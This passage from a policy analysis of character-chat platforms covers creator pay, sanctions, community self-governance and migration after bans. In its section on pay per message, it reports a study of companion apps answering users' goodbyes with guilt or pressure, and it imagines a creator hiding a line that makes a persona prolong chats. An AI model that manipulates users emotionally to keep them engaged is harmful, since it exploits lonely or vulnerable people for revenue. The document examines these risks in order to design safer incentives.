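Any creator can also escape a bad record by opening a new account. Duke Corvin's score is now 22,500, so his creator would do better to repost him on a new account if the copy would draw more than 22,500 chats a month. Switching accounts means giving up followers, which would be a large loss for a creator with 200,000 of them but almost no loss for one with four.

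A platform could keep new accounts off the leaderboards until their personas have drawn, say, 500 chats without an upheld breach. Users could still find these personas through search. However, the rule would mostly affect honest people. If five of every 100 new accounts belonged to returning offenders, it would also hold back the 95 genuine newcomers. Comparing new personas with the text of removed ones would be more precise, although a determined creator could rewrite the text.

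Recognition is more promising than demotion for small creators, since Gallus's award worked on people who had made only a few edits. A platform could reserve some front-page places for new personas that have passed review and fill them at random. Each of these personas would then have the same chance of a place, and creators would gain nothing by making theirs more sensational.

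## Paying creators

Awards and front-page placement cost a platform almost nothing. Paying creators costs more, but the platform can then withhold payment from those who break its rules. Payment also gives creators a financial interest in how readers behave, so it matters what the platform pays for.

### Current schemes

Poe, a chatbot marketplace run by the question-and-answer site Quora, lets people create bots with plain-text instructions, much like writing a persona. Its first payment scheme gave creators a share of the revenue from new subscribers their bots attracted, according to PYMNTS's *Quora Launches Monetization for Creators of AI-Powered Bots*. Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI* later put the payment at up to $20 per subscriber. In April 2024, Poe also began letting creators set a price that users pay per message. *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot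 Monetization* reports that only creators in the United States could use this option at first.

Poe advertises payments to creators for both messages and referrals. Creators who can program may set prices in thousandths of a cent and charge more for longer replies, according to Poe's *Bot Monetization API*. At a hypothetical 0.2 cents a message, a bot would need 10,000 messages to earn as much as one $20 referral.

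Melting, a Korean platform, pays creators a percentage of the in-app currency, Cones, that readers buy and spend on the creators' personas. Staff choose which personas qualify in a monthly contest. A creator with five winning personas becomes a "partner" and can take earnings as cash, while creators with fewer can only exchange their earnings for more Cones. The rates, in force since January 2026, depend on which chat mode readers use.

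| | Affection mode | Story mode |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's share, taken as cash | 2.5% | 1% |
| Creator's share, taken as Cones | 5% | 2% |
| Cash share if the persona is exclusive to Melting | 3% | 1.2% |
| Reader spending needed to reach the minimum cash withdrawal | 2 million won | 5 million won |

The minimum withdrawal is 50,000 won, or about $36, so readers have to spend roughly $1,400 in affection mode before a partner can withdraw any money. Few hobbyists will reach that threshold. The same spending earns a creator two and a half times as much in affection mode as in story mode, which gives creators a financial reason to write characters that suit affection mode. Melting may pay less for story mode simply because it costs more to run.

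Partners must be at least 19 to withdraw cash, and they must publish at least two new personas a month. Simple copies and personas that Melting has penalized don't count. Melting can end a partnership over illegal content, serious copyright infringement or rule-breaking text placed where reviewers won't look. It can also do so if a creator directs users to a competitor or publicly spreads "unverifiable content" that damages Melting's reputation. This last condition could make partners reluctant to complain in public, even about a real safety problem.

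Storychat pays people to recruit new users. Its *Referral Program* offers 20% of what a new user pays in their first 12 months, after payment fees, and 10% of what that user's own invitees pay. Its *Monetization & Visibility* gives the rate as 30%, possibly by adding the two together. The money goes to whoever shared the link, even if someone else wrote the persona, so a talented writer who never advertises earns nothing. MegaNova, a smaller service, also pays commission on referrals and nothing for chats.

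Wrtn, the Korean company behind the character-chat platform Crack, shares revenue with creators and buys some successful work outright, according to *Wrtn*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. Creators who sell their work get a sum up front plus a share of the credits that readers spend. The Korea Times' *WRTN raises $72 mil. in Series C funding round* (2026) reports that Wrtn's North American service, OOC, passed 10 billion won (about $7 million) in monthly revenue within three months of launch.

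The companion app Chai offered a $1 million prize to developers of language models rather than to people who write personas. Bishop describes Character.AI's latest creator tools, which consist of a guide, statistics and leaderboards.

### More work, better work and different work

Payment tends to make people produce more. When the Korean blogging service Brunch Story let readers send money to selected writers, those writers posted 30% more than the year before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brunch Story Officially Opens Support Feature... Any Writer Can Generate Revenue*. This is weak evidence because the figure has no comparison group and the service had picked its best writers.

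*Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms* (Burtch, Hong and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test. In a randomised experiment with a Chinese clothing retailer, offering customers money produced more reviews, but not particularly long ones. Telling customers how many other people had written reviews had a greater effect on length, and combining the two worked best overall. These effects may not be the same size for personas, because a good persona can take days to write and a review takes a few minutes.

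Character-chat platforms rarely need more personas, since most personas have very few readers and each new one adds to the reviewing work. A payment scheme is more useful if it improves personas or changes what they are about.

Paying creators can push them toward popular topics and also improve the quality of their work. In September 2007, a Chinese web portal began giving participating bloggers half the advertising revenue from their blogs. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, analysed 4.4 million posts by bloggers who joined and bloggers who didn't. The share of posts on popular topics rose by about 13 percentage points more among those who joined, and about half of this increase came from posts on the stock market, celebrities and salacious topics. The quality of participants' posts also improved relative to non-participants'. The effects were strongest among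 moderately popular bloggers, perhaps because they had both an audience to build on and room to grow.

Participants chose to join, so some may already have been planning to write for a larger audience. Still, the result is a warning for persona platforms. The most popular characters there are already more likely to be obsessive or controlling, and paying creators could lead to better-written characters of the same kind.

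*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2020), a study of about a million YouTube videos, found that advertising had the opposite effect on topics. YouTube allowed several ad breaks only in videos of at least ten minutes, and Kerkhof used this threshold to isolate the effect of advertising. Being able to add more breaks made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to duplicate popular content. Kerkhof argues that because viewers dislike ads and can easily switch to another channel that covers the same thing, creators who want to show more ads are better off making something viewers can't find elsewhere.

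Who sets the price may explain both results. The Chinese bloggers earned more by attracting more readers. On YouTube, adding an ad break is like raising a price, which is risky when many competitors offer the same thing. Poe's creators set their own prices, so they can charge more for a distinctive character than for one that resembles many others. Craft, an AI role-playing service, has drafted a similar scheme in which creators add a percentage of their choice to the cost of each message. On Melting, creators can't set prices, so they can earn more only by getting readers to spend more. If this reasoning is right, letting creators set prices should produce a more varied catalogue, but nobody has tested this on personas.

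### Bringing money into a hobby

Payment can also change how creators treat each other. In April 2015, Valve, which runs the Steam game store, let people sell mods for the game *Skyrim*. Players had shared these mods free for years. Mod makers kept 25% of each sale, and Valve and the game's publisher, Bethesda, took the rest.

Mods often build on other people's mods, and arguments about ownership began almost at once. The maker of a fishing mod, one of the first on sale, withdrew it after a dispute over another modder's animations. Some modders took their free work offline so nobody could copy and sell it. Valve cancelled the scheme after four days, refunded buyers and admitted that an established modding community was probably the wrong place to start.

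Personas are even easier to copy than mods, because they are only text. Selling them could also create legal problems for their creators. Someone who imitates a celebrity for free may be safe from claims over commercial use until they accept payment. Companies that own famous characters are likely to object more strongly when someone else profits from those characters.

Since 2018, Nexus Mods, a large mod repository, has given authors who opt in "donation points" from a monthly pool, based on how many different people download their mods. Authors can exchange the points for money, and players still get the mods free. A character-chat platform could similarly divide a pool by the number of different readers each persona attracts. This would limit the platform's costs, but each creator's share would shrink as more creators joined. TikTok's $2 billion Creator Fund, for example, paid creators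 "negligible sums" over three years, according to Fortune (2023).

Roblox pays far more. It paid creators $923 million in 2024, and people as young as 13 can cash out. *How Roblox Is Exploiting Young Game Developers*, a 2021 investigation by the video channel People Make Games, argued that the promise of riches attracted children who mostly earned little or nothing. At the time, creators needed at least 100,000 Robux, the platform's currency, to withdraw any money. Players paid about $1,000 for that many Robux, but creators received $350 for them. By 2025, Roblox had cut the minimum to 30,000 Robux and slightly raised the rate at which it converted them to dollars.

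The investigation relied on interviews, so it can't show how many young developers felt exploited. But designers of a scheme to pay persona creators should expect teenagers to want to join. Paying only adults, as Melting does, keeps children from chasing an income, but a platform may still make money from personas that children write without pay.

### Why pay per message is risky

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 user goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The apps answered 37.4% of them with emotional manipulation, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) recounts. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some implied that the user could not leave.

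In follow-up experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people do very little after saying goodbye, so even the largest increase may amount to only a few extra messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The replies also made participants more inclined to stop using an app that sent them.

Platforms and their models produced these replies, and nothing in the study shows that persona creators asked for them. The platforms' motive is clearly engagement. Minh Luong, who built a character-chat site called OpenCharacter, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the aim was to "just maximise engagement". The developer of another companion site had built a system that emails absent users messages such as "I miss you".

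Paying creators per message would give them the same motive, and they could easily act on it. Suppose a creator earns 0.2 cents per message, and 1,000 readers each exchange 30 paid messages a month with the persona. The creator earns $60 a month. The creator then adds a line to the hidden definition telling the character to find reasons to keep the reader talking. If this adds five messages per reader, the creator earns $70. Neither readers nor a reviewer who has time to check only the greeting would see the line.

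A creator may even have a stronger motive than the platform. If a reader becomes so annoyed that they quit, the platform loses everything they would have spent on any persona, while the creator loses only what they would have spent on the creator's own personas.

Pay per message also makes the heaviest users the most valuable to creators. Luong said the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. If messages rise in proportion to time, a creator earns as much from one of those heavy users as from six to eight average ones. Some heavy users will love long stories and others may be lonely or unwell, but the creator earns the same from both.

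Limits on use can reduce this problem. In September 2026, Wrtn announced that it would limit young users of Crack to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month, according to Money Today's *Three hours a day, 100,000 won per month... Rytton restricts youth access* (2026). For adults, a platform could cap what a creator earns from any one reader in a day. Readers could still chat as long as they liked, but the creator would earn nothing extra by keeping them up all night.

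### Choosing what to pay for

| Basis of payment | What brings the creator more money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | More chats, and longer ones | Rewards padding and pleading |
| Per returning reader | A character that readers come back to | Can reward dependence and endless cliffhangers |
| Flat grant | Getting selected by the platform and completing the agreed work | Depends on staff's taste, and gives no reason to improve the persona later |
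| Prize | Beating other entrants on the judges' criteria | Most entrants get nothing |

Paying creators for each reader who returns could make pleading unprofitable. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 readers in the earlier example come back the following week, and the creator gets 20 cents for each, for a total of $60, the same as before. If 30 of those 300 don't return because the line that keeps readers talking put them off, the creator loses $6 instead of gaining $10.

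These numbers are invented. Some manipulation would bring people back, so a character who says it will be miserable until the user returns tomorrow might do better under this scheme than one who protests when the user says goodbye. The platform would still need test conversations and a way for users to report pressure to return.

Roblox has moved some of its payments away from total playing time. Since July 2025, it has paid a game's creator a fixed 5 Robux when a player who has recently spent money on Roblox plays for at least ten minutes, provided the game is among the first three they play that day. Playing longer earns the creator nothing extra under this part of the scheme. A persona platform could likewise pay a creator once a day for each reader who has a conversation of reasonable length. That would still reward daily visits, so the platform might also limit the number of paid days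 per reader each month.

Flat grants remove the link between pay and engagement. The story-sharing site Wattpad announced a programme to give hundreds of writers stipends, mentoring and marketing, according to Passionfruit's *How Wattpad Is Helping Writers Make a Living*. A character-chat platform could use grants to commission personas its catalogue lacks, such as the well-made Victorian characters that one Reddit poster couldn't find. It could also pay half of each grant when the creator starts and half when the persona passes a thorough review.

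Melting combines a small guaranteed payment with its percentage. In its January guide, it promises creators an advance of 2,000 Cones for each persona that staff select, but its *What is a Rising Character?* gives the figure as 4,000. Melting deducts the advance from the persona's later earnings, and creators don't have to repay it if the persona earns nothing.

Prizes are the cheapest way to attract many entries, but they reward whatever the judges measure. Dataconomy (2024) describes how Chai let its app's users judge the models competing for its $1 million prize, and Chai Research's *Chai Prize* reports that the company had paid out $20,000 within a month of launch. A persona contest judged by chat counts would have the same fault as pay per message. A panel could instead read each definition and reward a frightening villain who never pressures the reader outside the story. However, the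 losers would go unpaid for their work, which matters more if many of them are teenagers.

Referral fees, like Storychat's, give creators a strong reason to advertise, though no reason to prolong a chat. After Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, several developers of small companion sites recruited its users on Reddit, where many teenagers were asking for alternatives. Creators who earn a share of each new user's spending might do the same. A platform could refuse to pay commission on users who turn out to be underage, and set rules for how creators promote their links.

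### Withholding pay

A platform that pays creators can punish a breach by keeping back some of their earnings. If it withholds k months of earnings, a creator earns m a month, and the chance of catching a breach is p, then:

Expected loss = p × k × m

A creator who earns $200 a month and has a 30% chance of being caught and losing two months' pay faces an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 × $200, or $120. For an unpaid creator, the expected loss is zero whatever the chance of being caught. Most creators are unpaid, so the sanction has no direct effect on them. But a small minority of personas attract most of the chats, so the sanction can still influence much of what readers see if the platform pays the creators of those personas.

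Whether an expected loss of $120 deters a creator depends on how much they gain by breaking the rule. If the breach raises earnings by 20%, or $40 a month, the extra income matches the expected loss after three months, and a longer breach pays off on average. Higher pay doesn't change this, because a creator on $2,000 a month would expect to lose $1,200 but would gain $400 a month, so the break-even point is still three months. To deter longer breaches, the platform has to catch more of them, catch them sooner, withhold pay for longer or take back the extra income.

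A breach that earns the creator nothing, such as leaving off a content label, is easier to deter, because even a small expected loss gives the creator a reason to check the form again.

Moderation mistakes do more harm when creators depend on the money. If moderators wrongly punish the creator earning $2,000 a month, that creator loses $4,000, which could be their rent money. The platform should therefore hold disputed earnings until the appeal is over and pay them in full if the creator wins.

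A platform should also keep creators' withheld pay in a separate account. If Character.AI had mixed that pay with its own money before its bankruptcy, its creators would probably now be waiting alongside its other creditors.

Withholding pay does not protect readers while the persona stays up. It can also give the platform a bad incentive, because the platform keeps the whole amount if readers still buy credits to chat with a persona whose creator no longer gets a share. If a persona is too harmful for its creator to earn money from it, the platform should not earn money from it either. For lesser breaches, the platform could put the withheld share into a fund for grants.

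### Unequal treatment on YouTube

YouTube has the longest record of using pay as a sanction. It can "demonetise" a video by limiting or removing its ads while leaving the video up. This became much more common in 2017, after advertisers left because their ads had appeared beside extremist videos.

Caplan and Gillespie (2020), in *Tiered Governance and Demonetization*, found that YouTube offered different groups of creators different rules, resources and protections when they lost advertising. In 2017, for example, a channel with fewer than 10,000 subscribers could appeal for human review only if the video had at least 1,000 views in the previous week. A small creator could therefore lose income through a software error and have no way to correct it. Many videos earn most of their money soon after release, so even a successful appeal could come too late.

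The inequality became visible in October 2017, when the YouTuber Casey Neistat complained that YouTube had removed the ads from a video raising money for victims of the Las Vegas shooting. Ads were still running on the television host Jimmy Kimmel's video about the same shooting. Large media companies could sell their own advertising on YouTube, which individuals usually couldn't, but to creators who didn't know this, the difference looked like favouritism.

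Caplan and Gillespie describe how YouTube creators who got no clear explanation for losing money developed their own theories about why. This shows a weakness of cutting pay as a sanction, because creators who think the platform is favouring celebrities or saving money won't learn which rule they broke. The creators' complaints don't show how often YouTube made mistakes.

Persona platforms could easily repeat this pattern. The former volunteer moderator described developers who protected creators with large followings, and a platform that takes a share of those creators' earnings has even more reason to protect them. The best safeguard is to apply the same rules and appeal rights to someone who earns $20 a month as to someone who earns $2,000. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act's requirements to explain decisions and handle complaints also apply when a platform restricts a creator's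 payments.

Creators also need to know how long a penalty will last. X, the social network, began replacing its revenue-sharing scheme in September 2026. Creators whose payments X had paused for a policy violation can't join the new scheme while the pause lasts, according to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*. A creator who expected to lose a month or two of income could lose far more, because the old scheme ended during the pause. A notice of withheld pay should therefore state the amount, the end date and what will happen if the scheme changes before then.

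## Letting creator communities govern themselves

A platform can set minimum rules for everyone, such as a ban on sexualising children, and let groups of creators add and enforce their own. Reddit works this way. Its paid administrators govern the whole site, while volunteer moderators in each forum, or subreddit, write local rules, remove posts and ban people. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) explains that when a whole subreddit becomes a problem, Reddit can hide it from search as a warning or ban it.

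Self-governance is appealing because creators know their own material. Writers of dark romance can probably judge better than a general reviewer whether a jealous lover needs a warning label. They can also hold each other to standards that would be unreasonable to impose on a whole platform.

### Who would do the governing?

Most character-chat platforms have no equivalent of a subreddit. Each persona belongs to one creator, and tags and follower lists don't give anyone authority over other creators' work. Creators gather on Discord and Reddit, but moderators there oversee discussions rather than the platform's personas. Even on JanitorAI's official Discord server and subreddit, moderators handle bans separately from the site.

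A platform would therefore have to build groups. Each would need written rules, a page for its members' personas, and moderators who decide what appears on that page. The moderators should probably have no other powers, so that they can't delete someone's work over a quarrel. If Mr Pettifer's creator joined a railway group that insists on historical accuracy, and the moderators found a locomotive from 1961 in Mr Pettifer's 1952 station, they could remove him from the group's page, but he would stay on his creator's profile. Reports that someone has broken the platform's minimum rules should go directly to the platform's staff, in case the group is the problem.

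JanitorAI already has one minimum rule that covers creators' outside groups. Its *Characters & Personas* allows creators to link to other websites or communities only if those spaces don't violate the platform's policies.

### Five thousand Minecraft servers

Anyone with a little technical skill can run a Minecraft server, and whoever runs it can make every decision alone. In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) contacted about 370,000 servers several times a day between 2014 and 2016. They analysed the 5,216 amateur servers that lasted at least a month and reported full information about their rules.

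Administrators implement many of these rules with small programs called plugins, such as one that lets players lock up their belongings and another that records who changed what. Frey and Sumner counted each server's governance plugins and sorted them by the problem they addressed. They measured a server's size by the maximum number of players its administrator allowed at once, and its success by the size of its core group, the players who returned every week for at least four weeks. Only 35% of administrators ever attracted a core group larger than just themselves, and fewer than 5% of servers had a core group of more than four.

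| Feature of a server's rules | On servers meant for more players | Link with a larger core group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Higher | Yes, increasingly so on larger servers |
| Range of problems covered | Wider | Yes on larger servers, but not after allowing for the number of rules |
| Rules that give the administrator more power | More common | None |
| Rules against bad behaviour | More common | No clear link |
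| Rules that protect memory and other computing resources | More common | Yes, increasingly so on larger servers |

Of the rules Frey and Sumner studied, those against bad behaviour most resemble persona moderation, but servers with more of them did not clearly keep more players. Rules about computing resources were associated with success, but persona creators rarely need such rules because the platform usually runs the model. The results are also correlations, so administrators may have added rules because they already had a loyal core group. Most importantly, the study measured whether people came back and did not measure their safety.

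They suggest that powerful administrators govern reasonably well because players can easily leave for another server. Evidence from Reddit casts some doubt on this. In *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, Smith and Hill (2026) studied 316 subreddits that had been through conflicts involving moderators, using snapshots taken about five weeks apart. The rules or the moderation team were more likely to change when members complained more about moderators, but departures of active members made little or no difference.

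The complaints and changes occurred in the same period, so some members may have been complaining about changes that had already happened. Still, a persona platform shouldn't assume that the threat of members leaving will keep a group's moderators honest. It should also give members a public place to object and a way to appeal to someone outside the group.

### Rules across three platforms

*Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 9,855 Minecraft servers, 67,462 subreddits and 45 unofficial servers for the role-playing game World of Warcraft. Older, larger or more active communities generally had more rules, although on Reddit age by itself was associated with fewer. These factors explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of rules. The median subreddit had seven written rules and the median World of Warcraft server had 81.

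Software classified 83.5% of the rules as norms, which say what people should or must do without naming a penalty. Frey and colleagues conclude that communities have much less need for rules with explicit consequences. But the finding covers only written rules, and moderators may still ban someone under a rule that mentions no penalty.

Frey and colleagues suggest that platforms give new communities a template of starter rules, perhaps copied from what a successful community used when it was new. A small group might struggle with the full rulebook of a large one. For a persona group, a template might cover warning labels, personas based on real people, and how to challenge a moderator. They also note that communities dealing with subjects such as self-harm may need more explicit ground rules.

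In 52,990 of the subreddits in their data, or 79%, nobody made five comments in a month. A group that quiet can't enforce anything, so a platform that lets everyone start a group could require several active members before it gives a group any moderating powers.

### How Mojang limits servers from above

Mojang, the company behind Minecraft, lets people host their own servers under a licence. Mojang's *Minecraft End(er)-User License Agreement (“EULA”)* prohibits commercial use without permission and bans hate speech, harassment, sexual solicitation and violent extremist content. Mojang can ban players who break these rules. *Minecraft EULA*, an unofficial guide for server owners, says Mojang can also block a server through the system that checks players' accounts. The guide adds that since August 2023, every server has had to be suitable for all ages and to state that it is not affiliated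 with Mojang.

Mojang has been particularly concerned about how servers make money. Under rules introduced in 2014, server owners could charge for entry if everyone paid the same fee, and could sell items that didn't affect play, but could not sell in-game currency. PC Gamer's *Notch defends Mojang against "literally worse than EA" accusation* quotes Mojang's explanation that it wanted to stop servers becoming "pay-to-win". Mojang later made the rules clearer and more flexible, partly because of a year of conversations with server owners, according to its *commercial usage guidelines updated*.

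This arrangement leaves the daily work to volunteers while Mojang keeps control of something their servers need. A character-chat platform usually has even more control, because it runs the model as well as the catalogue. It loses that control if creators can download a persona and run it elsewhere.

Mojang's approach also has faults that a persona platform could avoid. A requirement to suit all ages would leave a group of adult romance writers with little to decide. Mojang can withdraw the permissions in its usage guidelines without notice, and according to the unofficial guide, Mojang often doesn't announce policy changes on its official channels. Volunteers can't reliably enforce a minimum rule if they don't know it has changed.

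### What creators already do together

Creators have built much of what self-government needs without help from a platform. Nearly 400,000 people have joined JanitorAI's Discord server, and Forbes describes smaller servers that work like writers' rooms for particular tastes and fictional worlds. The creator of the werewolf roommate tries out plot ideas in a private group with five others. Some creators write guides for newcomers that are hundreds of pages long.

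Creators also share reusable parts. Graphika describes "lorebooks", files of background facts that a model can draw on, and says some skilled creators ask others to test and comment on theirs. Novices can start with someone else's settings.

A writers' room doesn't govern its members, because none of them can take down another's persona. But a rule may do more good when a respected colleague explains it during drafting than when a stranger sends a notice after publication, though no one has tested this on personas.

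The same methods can spread harmful personas. Since 2021, a community on the anonymous forum 4chan has held weekly contests for new personas on a set theme. Graphika found that some of the 2024 themes produced incest scenarios involving children. Some creators take commissions for custom personas, while others poll their followers and make whatever gets the most votes. These polls have sometimes prompted requests for sexualised young children. Contests and polls motivate creators because they offer quick recognition, which most creators never get from the platform. Members of eating-disorder communities have also shared instructions for building "coach" personas.

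Harmful groups can have standards of their own. Members of the eating-disorder communities disagreed about using insults about weight to encourage people to starve, but this was partly a dispute over methods. Some Reddit users thought personas that look like children went too far in sexual scenarios, while contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. Graphika studied only public posts, so its findings don't show how common such groups are among the many private ones.

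### Two groups, one test

Whether delegation helps depends mostly on the group's purpose. Members who want roughly what the minimum rules protect can apply those rules with more knowledge and tact than the platform can. But if a group exists to do what the rules forbid, good organisation makes it more dangerous.

Hearthside and Still Here are two invented creator groups. Hearthside has 40 adults who write slow-moving romance. Still Here describes itself as a refuge for people who self-harm, and its members make companions that never judge them.

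| Question | Hearthside | Still Here |
|---|---|---|
| What earns praise? | A convincing courtship | A companion who accepts self-harm and claims to do it too |
| What do the group's rules require? | Adult characters, warning labels and two test readers | Kindness, and no telling people to stop |
| Who would object to a harmful persona? | Test readers, and readers from outside the group | Probably nobody, because members want its approval |
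| What happens if moderators do their job well? | Fewer unlabelled or badly written personas | More consistent encouragement of self-harm |

Still Here could look like the better community. Its members are polite, its rules are clear and many people return every week, so it would do well on Frey and Sumner's measure of success. A platform that granted moderating powers based on activity and clear rules might approve it first.

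The platform should give Hearthside control of its own page but check a random sample of the personas there and watch the group's contests. If Hearthside began choosing winners by number of chats, its writers might gradually turn to creating obsessive lovers, even though nobody had joined to do that. The platform could then ask the group to change how it judges entries before taking away any powers.

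Still Here should get no power over personas, and trained staff should review anything its members publish. The harder decision is whether to close the group. Graphika notes that people often join such communities to feel less alone, and closing one could take away company they depend on. A platform might let a recovery group with trained leaders talk and share stories while the platform controls every persona. But if members use the group to exchange companions that encourage self-harm, the case for closing it is strong.

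Some groups will fall between these two. A group that writes about surviving abuse might help its members and still produce personas that distress other readers. The platform can start by letting such a group label and recommend personas, then extend its powers if the sampled personas are sound.

### Unpaid work and the risk of a strike

When a platform delegates governance to a community, volunteers still have to do the work. Suppose each of Hearthside's 40 writers finishes two personas a month, and two members spend 20 minutes each testing every persona. The testing takes about 53 hours a month. That is 80 minutes per writer if everyone shares it equally, but nearly 11 hours each if only five people do it.

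The work can also be unpleasant. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a researcher who moderates a history forum on Reddit, describes the extra work of keeping AI-generated material out of such communities as gruelling. Moderators of personas face abuse as well, and the former volunteer moderator described daily threats. Group moderators would also often have to reject the work of people they know.

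Platforms can make self-governance easier. Discord has let experienced volunteers contact its staff directly, worked with them to write guides, and offered formal training, according to *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation*. But *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that Discord, Reddit and Facebook have become less supportive of volunteers over the years, and sometimes openly hostile.

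The best-known breakdown happened on Reddit in 2023. That April, Reddit announced new limits on its API, which outside software uses to read and post to the site. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) explains that Reddit wanted to stop other companies from using its data to train AI. But the new price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests made popular independent apps too expensive to run, and many moderators relied on those apps for tools that Reddit's own app lacked.

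Almost 7,000 subreddits went private on 12 June, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). The blackouts continued on and off through the month. Reddit then replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen them. The volunteers could shut out millions of readers only as long as Reddit allowed it.

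The same year, many Stack Overflow moderators went on strike after the company stopped them from removing answers simply because AI had written them. An open letter had 122 signatures when The Decoder reported on it. The two sides negotiated a compromise in which the company agreed to let moderators remove AI-generated posts.

A persona platform that relies on volunteers should expect similar disputes, particularly when it changes the model or the tools they use. It could promise a month's notice of such changes, except in emergencies, and name a staff member who must answer moderators' objections. It should also decide, before any strike, what moderators will be able to shut down. If they control only their group's page, they can take it down in protest and readers can still use the personas. This protects readers but gives moderators less bargaining power than Reddit's moderators had, so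 the platform would need to take their objections seriously before they strike.

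## Creators who leave or go private, and the companies upstream

Creators who dislike a platform's rules can make a persona private, take it to a rival platform, or turn it into a file that people run on their own computers. A ban can therefore remove personas from a catalogue without reducing harm by the same amount.

### Three ways out

A creator can make a persona private just by changing a setting. Only the creator can then chat with it, so it can harm fewer people, and other creators no longer see it as an example. The platform still runs the model and can filter its replies, but moderators rarely see private text.

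Creators can usually move a persona to a rival platform by pasting its text into another form. The persona loses its followers and chat count, a small loss for most creators. Creators can also publish on several platforms at once, so a persona may already be available elsewhere when one platform bans it.

The third way out is to bypass the character-chat platform altogether. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* describes how this worked in 2023. The reporter downloaded an image file containing the character's text from Chub AI, then opened it in SillyTavern, a program on the reporter's own computer. No company sees the chat unless such a program sends it to a commercial model. People may do this for privacy rather than to escape a rule. One creator told 404 Media that with a hosted service, there was always a risk of someone reading what you write.

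### What Reddit's bans moved and what they stopped

Nobody has measured how many persona creators leave and how many go private, so the best evidence on displacement comes from Reddit. In 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared 22,211 r/fatpeoplehate users and 3,347 r/CoonTown users with similar Reddit users from outside the two forums.

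After the bans, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Those who stayed had used far more hate words than their matches, but this gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With a broader list of words, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Many former members became more active in other forums, but hate speech there did not rise significantly. Some set up replacement forums, but these died out within weeks or Reddit banned them.

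The study measured particular words on one site. A former member who took the same insults elsewhere would have counted as a success.

Some users did go elsewhere. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examined Voat, a Reddit imitator with little moderation. Voat's counterpart to r/fatpeoplehate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after it. The share about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, but the number rose from about 7 to about 260. A platform that tracked only the share could easily conclude that people had stopped leaving.

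Voat's growth still looks small beside what Reddit lost. In Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data, r/fatpeoplehate produced about 1.2 million posts and comments in roughly the five months before its ban, or about 680,000 every 90 days. Voat's 46,750 would be about 7% of that. The comparison is rough, because the counting methods may differ between the two datasets and people could also have gone to other sites.

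*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* followed two Reddit communities whose members moved together to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017, and in 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers compared the 120 days before each intervention with the 120 days after.

| Outcome | r/The_Donald | r/Incels | What it measures |
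|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% | How much the whole community wrote |
| Daily posts per active user | +31% | +123% | How much the remaining members wrote |
| Share of toxic posts | +42% | No significant change | How often software judged posts about the community's usual targets to be severely toxic |

Posts per user rose, as the second row shows, because casual members had dropped out rather than because people posted more after the move. The researchers found people with the same username on both sites, 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted 43% and 31% less, respectively, after moving. The rise in toxicity is harder to explain by casual members leaving, since the share of toxic posts also rose by about a third among the matched r/The_Donald users.

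Users who leave one site can also change the site they join. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six Voat communities devoted to ordinary subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. Toxicity in these communities doubled over the years of Reddit's bans. Few newcomers became central members, but newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, so they could change the tone through numbers alone. The researchers could not tell which newcomers came from Reddit. Still, a small persona site that takes in another platform's banned creators might change in the same way.

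Some users who leave a community move to a better one. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after Reddit banned two anti-feminist forums, more of their members began posting in a forum for people trying to leave that movement. Users who move to a fringe site also don't always behave worse there. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) cites research showing that politically polarised Twitter users were less toxic after moving to Gettr, a fringe network, probably because they met fewer opponents.

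### Copies travel more easily than creators

A persona creator who leaves a platform may have a whole collection to move, unlike someone leaving a Reddit forum, who has little to take. Civitai, a site where amateurs share AI models for making images, is a closer comparison. In May 2025, it removed models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found 33,804 designed to imitate a real person. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users copied about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a large general site for AI models. That is about 15% of the number found in the survey, though the copied models may have been the most popular ones.

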